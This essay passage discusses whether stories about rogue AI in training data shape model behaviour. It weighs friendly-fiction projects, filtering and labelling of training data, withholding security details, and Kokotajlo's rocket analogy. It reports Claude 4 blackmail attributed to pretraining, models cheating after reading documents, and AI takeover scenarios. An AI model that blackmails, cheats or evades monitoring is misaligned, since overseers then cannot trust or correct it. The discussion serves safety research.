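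Others want different stories. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, complains that people have given AI models thousands of frightening tales about AI, and calls for a better "imagination diet". Aaron Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, raised $5,000 towards generating about a billion tokens of friendly fiction. *Silicon Morality Plays* describes the resulting 5,000 AI-written novels, which are based on old plots and feature an AI companion that "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Tice and colleagues thank Silverbook's team for stories used in their experiments, so his idea has been seriously tested at least once, with poor results.

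A novelist who followed this advice completely could not write about a catastrophe. But she can borrow from the documents that did work, many of which showed an AI considering the bad option and then rejecting it. A takeover story can include a second AI that does this and explains why.

A third group would leave writers alone and change the training data. Companies could filter out stories about rogue AIs or label them as bad examples. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem texts, whereas labelling some stories can teach the model to treat similar, unlabelled ones as bad examples too. A writer who agrees can publish openly with a notice asking companies not to train on the text, but companies may ignore it, and fans will summarise the plot elsewhere. Publishing only in print or behind a paywall works a little better, but fewer people will read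 the story.

The case for filtering is stronger for security details. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that if the training data omits discussions of security measures, a misaligned AI will have to work out how to get around them itself, making it more likely to make a mistake that people notice. A story that accurately explains how to fool a real monitoring system could therefore do harm even if it portrays its AI as benevolent.

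Kokotajlo rejects the idea that safety should depend on which stories an AI learns from. In his jasmi.news interview, he compared an AI that would take over because it had read *AI 2027* to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should take the raccoons out, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. Likewise, companies should remove *AI 2027* from their training data, but nobody should trust a system that would otherwise have taken over. On this view, writers can publish such stories, and companies are responsible for the systems they build.

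His team's written version of the argument relies partly on a claim that now looks weaker. The team wrote that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and offered Claude 4 as an example of a model that behaves as its makers trained it to and not like a robot from a film. Anthropic now attributes blackmail by Claude 4 models largely to pretraining. A commenter on the post had already warned that an AI may fall back on characters it learned earlier when it faces situations that post-training doesn't cover. The team can fairly answer that more post-training then fixed the blackmail. The team also cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude cheats made Claude cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect.

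The rocket comparison still holds, because it doesn't depend on how strong the effect is. Its weakness is that companies may release systems that nobody should trust, just as astronauts may board a badly built rocket. Small influences on those systems could then matter, and it would be too late to help by telling everyone that the systems were badly built. Even so, the companies are in a much better position than a novelist to deal with those influences.

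The AI Futures Project admits one exception in its footnotes. If a scenario proved eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in that story instead of with R2-D2 or the Terminator. An expert the team consulted worried more about documents that name a real model, since a later version might take them as descriptions of itself. A writer can easily avoid that by inventing a name for the model.

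The author writing about the grain ports might take that precaution and a couple of others, then post her story where people can find it. She leaves out how the AI got past the port's monitoring software, which the plot doesn't need. She also adds a scene at a bank, where another AI handles the payment to the man who is blackmailing the minister. It works out that the payment would keep the grain moving and that probably nobody would notice. Then it stops the transfer and writes to its supervisor, who is at lunch, to explain that a program shouldn't decide in secret who runs a country's ports.
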